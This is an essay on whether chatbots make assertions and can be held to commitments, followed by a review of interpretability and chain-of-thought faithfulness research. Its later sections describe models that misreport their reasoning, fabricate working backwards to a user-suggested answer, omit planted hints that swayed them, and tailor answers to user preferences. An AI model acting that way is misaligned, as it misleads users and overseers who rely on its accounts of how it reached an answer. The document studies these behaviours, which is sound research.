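−ln σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

and r is the score. If the reward model scores the better answer 2 points higher, its error is about 0.13. If it scores the worse one 2 points higher, the error is about 2.13, and training adjusts its weights to bring that down. Developers then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from how it wrote before.

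Suppose a rater who knows about blueberries sees two answers to Ruth's question and prefers the one that warns against putting ash on them. Her preference reaches the language model only as a change in a score, without her reason for it. The father, by contrast, could have given his daughter a reason by telling her that whales breathe air.

But "statistical" is a poor word for the rater's standard. If most gardening websites recommended ash for every bed, a model trained only to predict text would tend to recommend it too. The rater can push the model away from that answer because it is wrong. Raters do make mistakes, and they may prefer answers that flatter them, so training on their preferences can also teach a model to give in too easily. Ruth could check for this by offering a bad counterexample, such as a rose that died in a hard frost a month after it got some ash. People also often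 correct small children without giving a reason, so a toddler who points at a cat and says "dog" may hear only "No, cat."

A better argument for a difference in kind is that a child can dispute the correction. The girl may say, "But it lives in the sea!", and her father owes her an answer. Before long she is correcting him. A model can't dispute a ranking during this kind of training, and the raters have no obligation to it. When Ruth gives the chatbot a reason in conversation, it can argue, but what she says usually doesn't change its weights, and it may tell the next gardener that ash is good for any bed.

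This shows that a child joins the game while she is learning it and a model doesn't, but it doesn't rule out the model joining afterwards. Brandom leaves it to psychologists and engineers to explain how anyone acquires an inferential ability, so an inferentialist who disqualifies models because of their training is adding a requirement to Brandom's account. The critics would do better to argue from what happens when Ruth and the chatbot talk.

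### In the game, but not playing

Arai and Tsugawa recommend inferentialism as a theory of what gives a model's words their meaning. The usual theory for language models is that a word's meaning is its distribution, the pattern of contexts in which it appears, but they think this explains too little. If meaning depended on a speaker's intentions, we would first have to find out whether models have any. Brandom's inferentialism explains meaning by the norms of a language, so we can ask what a model's sentence means without deciding whether the model has a mind.

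They also propose that truth for a model is a kind of consensus, which comes partly from people's ratings. Ruth's neighbour might object that the leaves would still have turned yellow if every rater had approved of ash on blueberries. Brandom would object too, since he thinks a whole community can treat a move as correct when it isn't. Their account of meaning doesn't depend on this proposal. The sentence about ash has the same consequences whoever or whatever produced it, and the account is useful because it separates what the sentence means from what the chatbot has done by producing it.

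Leighton's *Do LLMs Speak?* distinguishes responding to norms from owning them. A model responds to norms when it adjusts to a challenge and repairs what it said so that the conversation can continue. Someone who owns norms treats her claims as commitments for which others may hold her to account. Leighton argues that language models already do the first and so take part in linguistic practice, though they are not responsible agents.

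Wolfendale says much the same more briefly, and his phrase about being in the game without strictly playing it is the source of Belshaw's title. He compares a model's output to a rumour. There may be no particular person who intended a rumour, but people can still interpret it, question it and trace it back through the community that produced it. He thinks current models differ from people because we can ask people for their reasons and change their views.

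The comparison with a rumour fits a single sentence from a model better than it fits a whole conversation. Ruth can't ask a rumour why ash is good for the garden, but she did ask the chatbot, and it gave her a reason, then gave that up for a better one. If the chatbot lacks something a person has, the lack doesn't show in those two replies.

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, holds that what the model lacks could never show in any reply. In his view, the human side does all the normative work when a person talks to a model. Ruth decides whether the answer is correct, she or someone else is responsible for the consequences, and the sentence counts for something only if she takes it up. Being committed depends on having a position in a practice where others can challenge and punish you, and no behaviour can prove that you have one. So he thinks the model's capability makes no difference.

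That seems right about position in general. A woman may know the law better than any judge, but her knowledge doesn't make her one. Judges get their position from other people, who could also give it to someone new. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions might give artificial systems a position of this kind. His claim that models don't keep score themselves is less convincing. If Ruth told the chatbot that her soil was very chalky and that her blueberries had thrived in it for years, it might well point out that the two claims are hard to reconcile, and Ruth would have to treat that as a challenge because it would be a good one.

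### Two probes of an answer by Claude

In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad kept score of a real model's commitments. In November 2025, Muhammad asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends, and read the short answer as four commitments: adults should generally be free to choose their relationships and technologies; AI companions can give lonely people "genuine comfort"; they also carry risks, such as dependency and loss of privacy; and governments should therefore regulate them but not ban them.

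In the first probe, Muhammad changed the vocabulary, asking Claude to reconsider the question in terms of "emotional dependency", "manipulative targeting" and "commodification of intimacy". Such terms license inferences, as Brandom argues about the old insult "Boche", which licensed inferring that someone was cruel from their being German. Claude accepted all three terms. It agreed that companies might exploit loneliness for profit, and said this strengthened the case for strict regulation. It still opposed a ban, arguing that we regulate social media and dating apps without banning them.

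Muhammad thinks Claude adopted the words without accepting what follows from them. If companies are manipulating lonely people, those people's choices are less free, and the appeal to free choice should have weakened, but Claude left it unchanged. Claude also did not explain why such exploitation calls for regulation rather than prohibition.

In the second probe, Muhammad stipulated that long-term studies had found that AI companions make people more withdrawn and damage their mental health. Claude said at once that this conflicted with its earlier claims, and that a ban might be justified if the harm were severe, widespread and impossible to reduce. But it kept discussing what would follow *if* the data showed this, and it never said its claim about comfort had been false. Muhammad concludes that Claude described how a reasonable person would revise her view but did not quite revise its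 own.

The probes are a good idea, but the results don't support so strong a conclusion. Muhammad asked Claude to suppose a finding and didn't report a real one, so it was reasonable for Claude to answer with an "if". The finding also wouldn't make the claim about comfort false, since something can comfort people and still leave them worse off, as whisky may. Claude did have to give up the idea that the comfort outweighs the harm, and its new position on bans mostly does that. It is fairer to complain that Claude didn't revisit free choice in the first probe, though the same complaint would apply to many people who write about regulation. Muhammad ran only one short exchange with one model and didn't ask any people the same questions.

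Muhammad expects the objection that people hedge like this all the time, and answers that people can be held to what they said. If Ruth's neighbour denies on Friday what he told her on Monday, she can remind him, and he has to explain himself. Muhammad sees nothing that holds Claude to its statements in a comparable way. This argument is stronger than the one based on the probes, and it doesn't depend on their results. Even if Claude had said outright that its claim about comfort was false, Muhammad could still have asked whether anything held it to that retraction.

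### What a chatbot does when it "asserts"

The chatbot either asserted that ash is good for any bed or did something that looked very much like asserting it. Philosophers have proposed several accounts of what it might have been doing if it wasn't asserting.

On one account, a chatbot can make assertions by proxy, as a spokesman does, and the company it speaks for is then committed to them. This account suits a shop whose chatbot quotes its opening hours but fits Ruth's case poorly. The firm that built her chatbot probably has no view about ash, and nobody there knew the sentence existed. Sambrotta rejects the proxy account for most conversations with chatbots because the chatbot isn't speaking on behalf of any identifiable person or body.

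Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne say that chatbots make proto-assertions, which puts them somewhere between a thermostat and an adult, near a child who is learning to talk. Sambrotta objects that a child partly grasps inferential norms, while a model responds to norms about which words go together. A model that correctly answered many questions like the azalea one, about combinations of plants and soils it had not encountered, would show at least some sensitivity to what follows from what.

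The comparison with a child has a different fault, because the chatbot isn't partway through a child's development. A two-year-old knows very little about what follows from her words, but she wants things, remembers what she was told yesterday and minds when people are cross with her. The chatbot may do none of these things, even though it knows far more soil chemistry than Ruth does.

A third account, from Sambrotta, treats the conversation as make-believe. It draws on the philosopher Kendall Walton's work on games of make-believe in which people are interested in the prop itself. Someone who says that Lecce is in the heel of Italy imagines a boot because it is a convenient way to locate the town on the map. Likewise, Ruth talks as if a knowledgeable gardener were advising her because it is a convenient way to get the information the model can provide. This explains why the output looks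 so much like assertion without assuming that the model asserts anything.

The make-believe account doesn't describe Ruth very well. She isn't imagining anything when she decides to keep the ash off her blueberries. A story in which a gardener warns her about ash would give her no reason to believe the warning. If she is right to act on the chatbot's words, it must be because they are reliable, and make-believe doesn't explain their reliability. Sambrotta adds his own term, "degenerate speech acts", for performances that have the form of assertions but no agent to take on the commitments. He has in mind J. L. Austin's idea that a speech act can misfire, as a wedding does if the person conducting it has no authority to marry anyone. The term is apt if there is no such agent, but it gives no independent reason to think there isn't one.

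Cappelen and Dever would take the exchange at face value. They start from everyday observations about what ChatGPT does and credit it with the mental states those actions require. If it answers questions, and answering requires knowledge and belief, then it has both. Critics will object that saying "it answers questions" already assumes it has the mental states they deny it has.

In *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, Tiehen argues that chatbots can't assert anything because they can't have the necessary intentions. He starts from the view that to assert that it is raining is to intend to make someone believe it by getting her to recognise that intention. Only a speaker who understands beliefs and intentions can do this, and understanding them means understanding what causes what. Tiehen follows the computer scientist Judea Pearl in holding that no system can learn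 about causes from correlations alone. For example, church records from Murcia in Spain, for 1600 to 1836, show that rain was 71 per cent more likely on a given day if the church had prayed for it in the previous month. The correlation would be the same whether the prayers brought the rain or droughts led both to prayers and, in that climate, to rain.

Pearl's point about correlations is sound, but a model's training text also includes people's explanations of why prayers and rainfall go together, and reports of what happened when someone intervened in one thing to change another. A model could learn about causes from these much as a student does from a textbook. Tiehen's account of assertion is very demanding. Leighton mentions a two-year-old who points at a cookie and says "want". She is plainly communicating, but she probably doesn't intend anyone to recognise her intention.

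Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn's "AI assertion" (2023) proposes a test for assertion that fits better with Brandom's account. An asserter's output must have the function of describing how things are, and others must be able to sanction the asserter for getting it wrong. Butlin and Viebahn think a model trained to be accurate may meet the first condition but fails the second. Sambrotta thinks even meeting both would not be enough, because the system would also have to respond to inferential norms as norms.

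Whether Ruth can sanction the chatbot depends on what counts as a sanction. She can't fine or embarrass it, but she can stop believing what it tells her about plants. In *Making It Explicit*, Brandom allows punishments that consist only in losing some further right, such as the right to attend a festival, and losing authority with Ruth is a loss of that kind. She would also stop trusting a broken thermometer, but a thermometer can't regain her trust by explaining what went wrong. The chatbot made a fair start on that when it brought up the acidity of the soil. If sanctions have to hurt, Ruth can't sanction the chatbot, and nobody could sanction a being with sapience but no sentience. An inferentialist who agrees with Brandom about sapience should therefore not require sanctions to hurt.

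### Can Ruth make it committed?

Brandom says that people institute norms by treating each other's performances as right or wrong. Ruth treated the chatbot as having made a claim, and held it to that claim until it conceded. One might conclude that the chatbot was committed to the claim because she treated it as committed.

Treating something as having a status sometimes gives it that status. Paper is money because people accept it as money. But treating something as a debtor makes it one only if it could in some way settle the debt. If Ruth's son lends his teddy bear five pounds and reminds it of the debt, the bear doesn't owe him anything, because nothing it does could count as paying.

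Making an assertion brings an obligation to give reasons for it, and the chatbot could meet that obligation. It defended its claim when Ruth asked why, and withdrew it when she told it about the blueberries. So Ruth's attitude, unlike her son's, was directed at something that could respond to it.

In his work on Hegel, Brandom also argues that one person's attitude is not enough, because statuses depend on *mutual* recognition, in which each side treats the other as able to hold it to account. Adults treat small children as making claims before the children quite are, and this is reasonable partly because the children come to treat adults the same way. The chatbot can tell Ruth that two of her claims conflict. A critic will say that it produces the sentence without holding her to anything, and it won't think less of her if she ignores the point. Ruth is under some pressure to answer, but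 only because the sentence is correct, and she would feel the same pressure if she had read it in a book.

I think the chatbot has a status here, but a thin one. Within the conversation, there is a real difference between its being entitled to the claim "good for any bed" and not, and its replies respond to that difference. If Ruth said it was still entitled to the claim after the story of the blueberries, she would be scoring it incorrectly. She would have had nothing to score if the system had replied at random.

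### Commitments after the conversation ends

Jacob Browning, a philosopher at Baruch College, discusses his work in AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *Unmasking the Fake Minds of Large Language Models*. He takes from Kant the idea that making a claim requires a unified self, one that persists and takes responsibility for what it believes. He accepts that language models understand in the loose sense of being competent with language, but he doesn't think something that predicts the next token can be such a self.

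A speaker probably doesn't need to remember giving advice to be committed to it. Suppose an old gardener with severe amnesia tells Ruth to put ash on everything. The next day he has forgotten the conversation, but she can show him a note of it in his own handwriting. The advice is still his to stand by or take back, and she was right to treat him as committed to it overnight.

With a chatbot it is harder to say whose advice it was. The same weights may be serving thousands of other conversations, including one in which the chatbot tells somebody to keep ash away from fruit bushes. If the speaker is the network, it is committed to contradictory claims, and nobody is in a position to confront it with both. If the speaker is instead the chatbot in this one conversation, its commitments are consistent, but once Ruth closes the window, no speaker remains to be held to them. If she pastes the old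 exchange into a new window, the chatbot will probably apologise for the mistake, but it might apologise just as readily for a mistake made by another company's chatbot if she told it that the words were its own.

Even within a conversation, the chatbot has an unusual relationship to its earlier claims. They are part of its input whenever it produces a token, and in that sense they bind it. But an engineer could change them between replies, and the chatbot might then defend words it never produced.

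Some chatbots now save notes from earlier conversations, which helps Ruth when she says in June that she got bad advice in March. For the chatbot to have a reputation, she and other gardeners would also have to be able to compare what it told them, and its standing with all of them would have to depend on how it accounted for the differences. Companies could arrange something like this, and then most of Muhammad's complaint about the missing score would no longer apply.

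A commitment can be temporary. In a debating club, a speaker may be bound by what she said only until the end of the evening, but nobody would rely on her speech to make a practical decision. People use chatbots for advice that they will act on next week or next year, so a commitment that ends with the conversation is too short for that purpose.

### Who answers for the blueberries?

Suppose Ruth had not talked to her neighbour and had lost a row of blueberries that took her six years to grow. The chatbot could explain the mistake, but it couldn't replace the bushes. Fenoglio and Muhammad both conclude that responsibility has to stay with people and institutions, and the tribunal in the Air Canada case held the airline responsible. Muhammad also cites reports of American judges who warned lawyers about filing documents that contained cases made up by a chatbot. A lawyer who files such a document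 is responsible for its claims, whatever their source.

This is good policy, but it doesn't prove that chatbots assert nothing. If an apprentice at a garden centre had given Ruth the same advice, the garden centre might have had to pay for the blueberries, but the apprentice would still have made the claim. The party that pays for the damage need not be the one that gives the reasons.

When a chatbot gives the reasons for a decision it doesn't make, those reasons can give a false impression. Suppose a council uses a chatbot to explain why it refused Ruth a grant for her orchard. She points out that the explanation relies on a rule about commercial growers, and she isn't one. The chatbot agrees fully and withdraws the reason. She has won on the score for that conversation, but the refusal stands until an official withdraws it, and no official has read what she wrote.

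## A language model that explains how it adds

The council's chatbot had to explain a decision that officials had made. A chatbot may seem better placed to explain its own answer, since whatever led to that answer happened inside it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic asked the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku to give 36 + 59 in one word. It answered 95. When they asked how it had got that, it replied that it had added the ones to make 15, "carried the 1", and added the tens to make 9.

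Schools teach this method, and the steps lead to 95. But the researchers had also traced the calculation inside the model and found no carrying.

### Tracing a sum

Single units in a language model are hard to interpret because each one responds to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a second network to imitate the model using 30 million "features", many of which respond to something a person can recognise. One feature, for example, is active when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9. To see what the features did in arithmetic, they ran all 10,000 sums from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99. They then drew an attribution graph, a diagram showing which features increased or reduced the activity of others in computing 36 + 59.

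The graph has two main routes, which run side by side. One works out roughly how big the answer is, and the other works out its last digit:

| | The model's description | The traced calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Last digit | 6 + 9 = 15, so write 5 | A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5 |
| Carrying | Carry the 1 | No such step found |
| Tens | 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 | Something near 36 plus something near 60 gives something near 92 |
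| Answer | 95 | A number near 92 that ends in 5 |

The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, and the next nearest, 85, is seven away. So the rough route can be off by a few units without making the answer wrong.

To check the graph, the researchers suppressed features in the original model. Suppressing those for the final 6 made it answer 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the ones column. Suppressing those for the final 9 made it answer 91, which is harder to explain. Both wrong answers kept the 9 in the tens place. Someone who carries has to add the ones before she can settle the tens, but the model still got the tens digit right when it got the ones digit wrong.

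The model also uses this method in text that doesn't mention a sum. The feature for 6 plus 9 is active when the model completes a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year of publication is 1995, which is 1959 plus 36. When the researchers swapped in the feature for 9 plus 9, the model's prediction changed to 1998. So the model hadn't simply memorised the answer to 36 + 59. It has a general competence at adding, which differs from the one it described.

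Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learnt each skill. It learnt to add because training adjusted its weights to improve its predictions, but that process gave it no information about the method it ended up using. It learnt to explain addition from text in which people explain the carrying method they use themselves.

The description is partly right, since the model has memorised the table for one-digit numbers, as many people have. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts it as an incomplete explanation and describes such cases as "lossy, not false". That seems too generous. The model omitted the rough estimate, but it also reported carrying a 1, and as far as anyone can tell it didn't.

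Skemp's schoolboy was in the opposite position. He could have described exactly how he got 0.08, but the description wouldn't have justified it.

### How much the tracing shows

This kind of tracing gave its inventors a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are the successes. The graph describes the imitation network, which doesn't reproduce the original perfectly, so the researchers fill the gaps with "error nodes" that nobody can interpret. The method takes as given how the model moves information from one word to another, so it can't explain why the model used information from particular words. People also chose the labels for the features.

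The evidence that the model uses two routes is therefore stronger than the evidence that it has no third. Suppressing the features in the original model changed its answers, so those features contribute to them. The part of the calculation that the graph leaves out could include a carrying step, though it would have to be a step the model does not need.

Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations have since replicated and extended the method, according to Neuronpedia, a website for this kind of research. Other tools for looking inside models have had mixed results. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether three of them helped one model predict how changes to a prompt would change another model's behaviour. The predicting model did no better with the tools than by reading the conversation.

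The researchers established the true effects by changing the prompts and running the model again, which needs no access to its insides. A model called Gemma had misinterpreted a line of code that picks a random number. With the settings 10 and 2, the code gives a number from 2 to 11, but Gemma's answer was 2 to 9. The code called the two settings "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the error fell from 26 answers in 30 to 1, which showed that the original names had caused it.

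Someone could test the explanation about carrying in a similar way, by collecting the model's mistakes over thousands of sums. A person who forgets to carry when adding 36 and 59 gets 85, not 105, but a model whose rough estimate is too high could well answer 105.

### Reasoning written before the answer

Claude had to give a one-word answer and explain it afterwards. A chain of thought, by contrast, can be part of the process it describes. If Claude had written out the column addition first, it would have produced the next digit from text that included the carried 1, and "I carried the 1" might then have been true.

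An explanation is *faithful* if it matches the process that produced the answer. Barez and colleagues break faithfulness into four requirements. Suppose a model has to find the perimeter of a right-angled triangle whose shorter sides are 5 and 12. It writes that the third side is 13 and the perimeter is 30.

- The steps must be relevant, so that changing the 13 would change the answer.
- The answer must depend on the steps. If the prompt contained the false line "5 + 12 + 13 = 32" and the model copied the 32 from there, its work on the third side would be for show.
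- The explanation must be complete enough to include every important cause, though not every multiplication.
- The reasoning should be sound.

Barez and colleagues are undecided about whether a faithful explanation must be sound. They are right to hesitate, because a model that reasons badly could still describe that reasoning faithfully. They also describe models that correct their mistakes without saying so. Such a model might write that the third side of a triangle is 16, use 13 a few lines later, and get the perimeter right, though anyone who followed the written steps would get it wrong.

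Lindsey and colleagues found Claude 3.5 Haiku reasoning backwards. They asked it to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and said that they had worked the answer out by hand and got 4. The model can't easily calculate that cosine. It wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5. (The true value is about 0.76 in radians and 0.92 in degrees.) The tracing showed that the model got 0.8 by dividing the suggested answer by 5. When the researchers suggested other answers, the model wrote steps that led to those instead. But when the problem needed only the square root of 64, which the model knows, it wrote 8 whatever answer they suggested.

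### Planted hints

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced a simpler way to detect a mismatch between a model's explanation and its calculation, without tracing the calculation, in "Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think" (2023). They gave models multiple-choice questions after worked examples in which the correct option always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that letter, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent. According to Barez and colleagues, the models' explanations never mentioned the pattern. The models instead gave reasons why the chosen option was correct, even when it was wrong.

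Yanda Chen and colleagues applied the idea to reasoning models in "Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think" (2025). They asked exam questions with and without a hint, using six kinds of hint. When the hint changed the model's answer, they checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did so 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39 per cent. The chains that omitted the hint tended to be longer than the ones that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

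Later measurements are mostly higher. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, put the same six kinds of hint to twelve models whose weights are public. Each hint pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases the model switched to that answer, and it acknowledged the hint in 7,161 of them, or 69.7 per cent. The rates ran from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The size of the model made little difference, but the kind of hint made a great deal:

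| What the hint said about the wrong answer | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| The model itself gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question list it as the key | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 77.7% |
| Someone got it by breaking into the answer key | 79.4% |

The sixth hint, which moved the favoured option to first place, rarely changed an answer. Young suggests that training may have taught models to report cheating, but that admitting they deferred to a professor or to their own earlier answer may conflict with training to reason independently.

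DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in this study and 39 per cent in the earlier one. Young's hints were blunter, and the two studies may not have counted the same things as an acknowledgement. The counting method greatly affects the score. The figures above come from a language model that judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method, which began by searching for telltale words, gave 97.3 per cent for the professor hint instead of 53.9. Reasoning that includes "the professor says C, but let me work it out" and then argues for C mentions the professor without acknowledging that the hint influenced the answer.

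Where a cue appears also affects whether a model admits to using it. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) tested fifteen models with cues about what a user would like to hear. All fifteen were more likely to admit tailoring an answer when the cue was in the user's own message than when they found it through a tool, for example in an email chain. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably make them more likely to admit this.

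Young also counted telltale words in the reasoning and in the final answer separately. They appeared in about 87.5 per cent of the chains but only 28.6 per cent of the answers, and for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B the figures were 93 per cent and zero. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), models almost never mentioned the hint in the answer without also mentioning it in the reasoning. These were exam questions that asked for one of four letters, and a candidate who writes "C" without explaining how she chose it isn't hiding anything. The pattern looks like concealment, and Young writes of models suppressing what they know, but a model that denied using the hint when asked would be stronger evidence of it.

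Some switches to the hinted option may also happen by chance, since there are only three wrong options. The more careful test in *CRoS* (2026) therefore uses open-ended questions that the model answers correctly without the hint.

Even a perfect hint test shows only that an explanation left out one cause. The steps it did include may also have influenced the answer. A student who hears that her professor favours C may read C more charitably, find a real argument for it and be convinced by that argument. If she reports only the argument, her account is incomplete but not invented. The model that wrote 0.8 for the cosine did invent its account. Counting how often explanations acknowledge a hint can't distinguish incomplete accounts from invented ones.

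### Four identical pairs of stockings

People also leave out causes when they explain their choices. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described the best-known experiment in "Telling More Than We Can Know" (1977). They laid out four pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked passers-by which was the best. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When asked why, they talked about the stockings, and none mentioned position. When the experimenters suggested that position had affected their choice, nearly all denied it.

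In another study, people who had memorised the words "ocean" and "moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a brand of detergent. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, that their mothers used it, or that they liked the box.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked about the causes of their behaviour often rely on common ideas about why anyone would do such a thing, rather than on introspection. A stranger who hasn't taken part would give much the same account. Lindsey and colleagues say something very similar about Claude's explanation of how it did its sum.

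Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied in 1978 that the experiments asked people for something they couldn't have known, because the experimenters had discovered the effects by comparing many people, while each participant had seen only her own choice. They also complained that the theory was hard to refute, because it treated any correct report as a lucky guess. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people report quite accurately on what they are attending to if they think aloud while they work, but go wrong when asked afterwards about things they never attended to.

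Ben Newell and David Shanks (2014) offered another explanation for the result of the stocking study. Suppose a shopper looks at the pairs from left to right, compares each with the one before, and tends to prefer the latest. Position then affects her choice only through how good each pair seems when she reaches it. If she says that the last pair felt softer, she may be correctly reporting what she acted on, even though that pair was no softer than the others.

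That defence doesn't cover every case. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. They then used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked people why they had chosen it. People didn't notice most of the swaps. One man explained that he liked earrings, but the woman he had actually chosen wasn't wearing any, so the earrings can't have influenced his choice.

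Experiments on models avoid the complaint about comparing groups. A researcher can ask the same model the same question with and without the hint, but cannot give a shopper the same first look at the stockings twice. So it is easier to show that a particular explanation left out a cause when it comes from a model than when it comes from a shopper.

The comparison with people should also take the task into account. Most adults can think aloud through 36 + 59, and if they carry, they know it. But few could say how they got from 6 + 9 to 15, except that they just know. Claude did the whole sum the way we do 6 + 9, with no steps that it wrote down or could look back on. A person in that position would normally say "I just knew", but Claude described a procedure.

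### Justifying an answer and causing it

One might conclude that Claude understands what justifies its answer but not how it arrived at it. The mechanic who hears a failing wheel bearing is in much the same position, and people don't usually doubt her knowledge of cars because of it. Claude's explanation does justify 95, and a doubter could check the answer by following the steps.

But reciting the steps is poor evidence that the model sees why they work, since the method is in thousands of schoolbooks. A tester could ask it to add 3 feet 6 inches to 5 feet 9 inches. The digits are the same as in the original sum, but a foot has twelve inches, so the answer is 9 feet 3 inches. A model that could explain why we carry at twelve here and at ten there, and do the same for hours and minutes or an invented system of units, would have a better grasp of why carrying works than many of the pupils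 Skemp wrote about.

Someone else might object that even if carrying is a good reason for answering 95, it wasn't *Claude's* reason. Donald Davidson made the general point in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963). If a man visits his sick aunt only to borrow money, her illness is a reason for him to go, and he may know it, but he doesn't go for that reason. Boghossian's taking condition would also imply that carrying wasn't Claude's reason, because Claude didn't reach 95 on account of the steps it listed.

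Keith Lehrer's example of a lawyer who believes in tarot cards tests this view. The lawyer reads in the cards that his client is innocent of a murder. He then reviews the evidence and finds a complicated but sound argument for the client's innocence. The crime is so horrible that the argument alone would never have persuaded him, and he believes its conclusion only because of his faith in the cards. Lehrer held that the lawyer knows his client is innocent, because he has the argument and sees that it is sound. Many philosophers disagree, but even they would let him use the argument in court.

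Brandom's account helps here because he, like Sellars, separates what justifies a claim from what causes someone to make it. In *Articulating Reasons* he discusses people who sort chicks by sex. As he heard the story, they believe they do it by sight, but research has shown that they rely on smell. Even though they are wrong about the process, a farmer who knows they are reliable can credit them with knowing that a chick is male.

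A scorekeeper can treat Claude in the same way. Claude claimed that 36 + 59 is 95 and that it got the answer by carrying. It is entitled to the first claim because the column addition supports it and because Claude's usual way of adding is reliable. The tracing undermines only the second claim, which Claude should withdraw. The question "How did you get that?" makes it easy to confuse justifying an answer with describing how it was computed, since a teacher who asks it usually wants a justification and would be satisfied with the column addition. If Claude had answered "It's 95, because 6 and 9 make 15, and 3, 5 and the carried 1 make 9," it would have said nothing false.

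So for the sum, the more favourable conclusion is roughly right. It is much harder to defend in the experiments with hints. Causes can still matter to entitlement on Brandom's account, since Ben stopped relying on Ana's eyes once he knew what the lamps did to them. Suppose a model tells a patient that two drugs are safe together and gives a plausible argument about how the liver breaks them down. The patient can't assess the argument, so she relies on the model to have based its answer on the chemistry. If the model picked the answer because she mentioned that her brother thought so, and then wrote an argument to fit, its answer gives her no more support than her brother's opinion. If he had thought the opposite, the model would have written an equally plausible argument for that.

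An argument can become a speaker's reason for a claim after the speaker has made it. Suppose a pharmacist shows that the model's argument about the liver is mistaken. If the model then withdraws its advice, the advice had come to depend on that argument, whatever first led the model to give it. If the model keeps the advice and finds a new argument, neither argument was its reason. The patient could find out which is true by challenging the model, but only if she or the pharmacist knew enough chemistry to see the mistake in the first argument.

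## Models tested on knowledge of their own states

Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a false account of how it added 36 and 59, but a speaker may be wrong about one inner process and right about another. Most people know when they are hungry, even though few can say how they recognise a face. A host may infer that a guest is hungry because she keeps glancing at the biscuits, but the guest knows it without observing her own behaviour. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses hunger to explain privileged access, a way of knowing one's own states that nobody else has.

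Because of the gaming problem, a model's fluent talk about its inner life is weak evidence. Researchers have therefore looked for states they can check independently and for ways to rule out well-informed guesses.

### Self-knowledge and good guesses

A chatbot that says it is a neural network trained on text is right, but its developers may have trained it to say so. It could then give the answer without examining its own internal states.

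*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets conditions on a model's report of its own state that exclude such cases. The report must be accurate. It must also depend causally on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. This causal link must be internal to the model. A model that reads three paragraphs it has written about bread and concludes that it is thinking about bread does not meet this last condition, because any other reader could draw the same conclusion from the text.

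In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comsa and Shanahan (2025) defend a less demanding definition, which drops the condition about outsiders. On their view, a model introspects if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped to cause the description. Their example is temperature, the setting that controls how often a model picks a less likely token. They asked Gemini models to write a short sentence about elephants, then judge from the sentence whether their temperature was high or low. High temperatures tend to produce stranger sentences, so the temperature could have helped to cause a correct answer. Comsa and Shanahan don't require immediate access, because philosophers and psychologists dispute whether even people have it.

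Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, argue that a system can report its own state correctly, and because of that state, without introspecting. In their example, an experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes. He reads it and correctly says he has a fever. The fever caused the reading and the reading caused his report, but he hasn't introspected. They propose that introspection must be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. Without the limit on computation, an engineer with a copy of the network could work out everything in it, so no model would have privileged access to anything.

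They also repeated the elephant test with four GPT and Gemini models. They asked for a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a computer game), and either specified that it should be factual or crazy or left the style open. The models nearly always called their temperature high after a crazy sentence and low after a factual one, regardless of the actual setting. In a second study, models judged their own temperature no better than other models did from the same prompt and sentence, and none of them beat chance. The models in that study therefore did not meet even the lighter definition, which requires accuracy.

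The lighter definition is defensible. People learn that they are impatient or talk too much from the same evidence their friends have, and we still call it self-knowledge. But if an outsider can always judge a model as well as it judges itself, we learn nothing by asking the model about itself that we couldn't learn by watching it.

### Predicting one's own answers

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) reported the first large test of whether a model knows itself better than another model can. The experimenters asked models about their behaviour in imaginary situations. For example, what would be the second letter of the model's reply if someone asked it to continue "Near the summits of Mount"? If the model would reply "Fuji", the right answer is "u". The experimenters asked for a property of the reply, rather than the reply itself, because a model could give the reply just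 by continuing the sentence.

They trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, then trained a different model on the same facts about the first. If the examples were all that either could go on, the outsider should have done as well. On sets of tasks that neither had trained on, the results were:

| Model whose behaviour was predicted | Its own accuracy | The other model's accuracy |
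|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama) |

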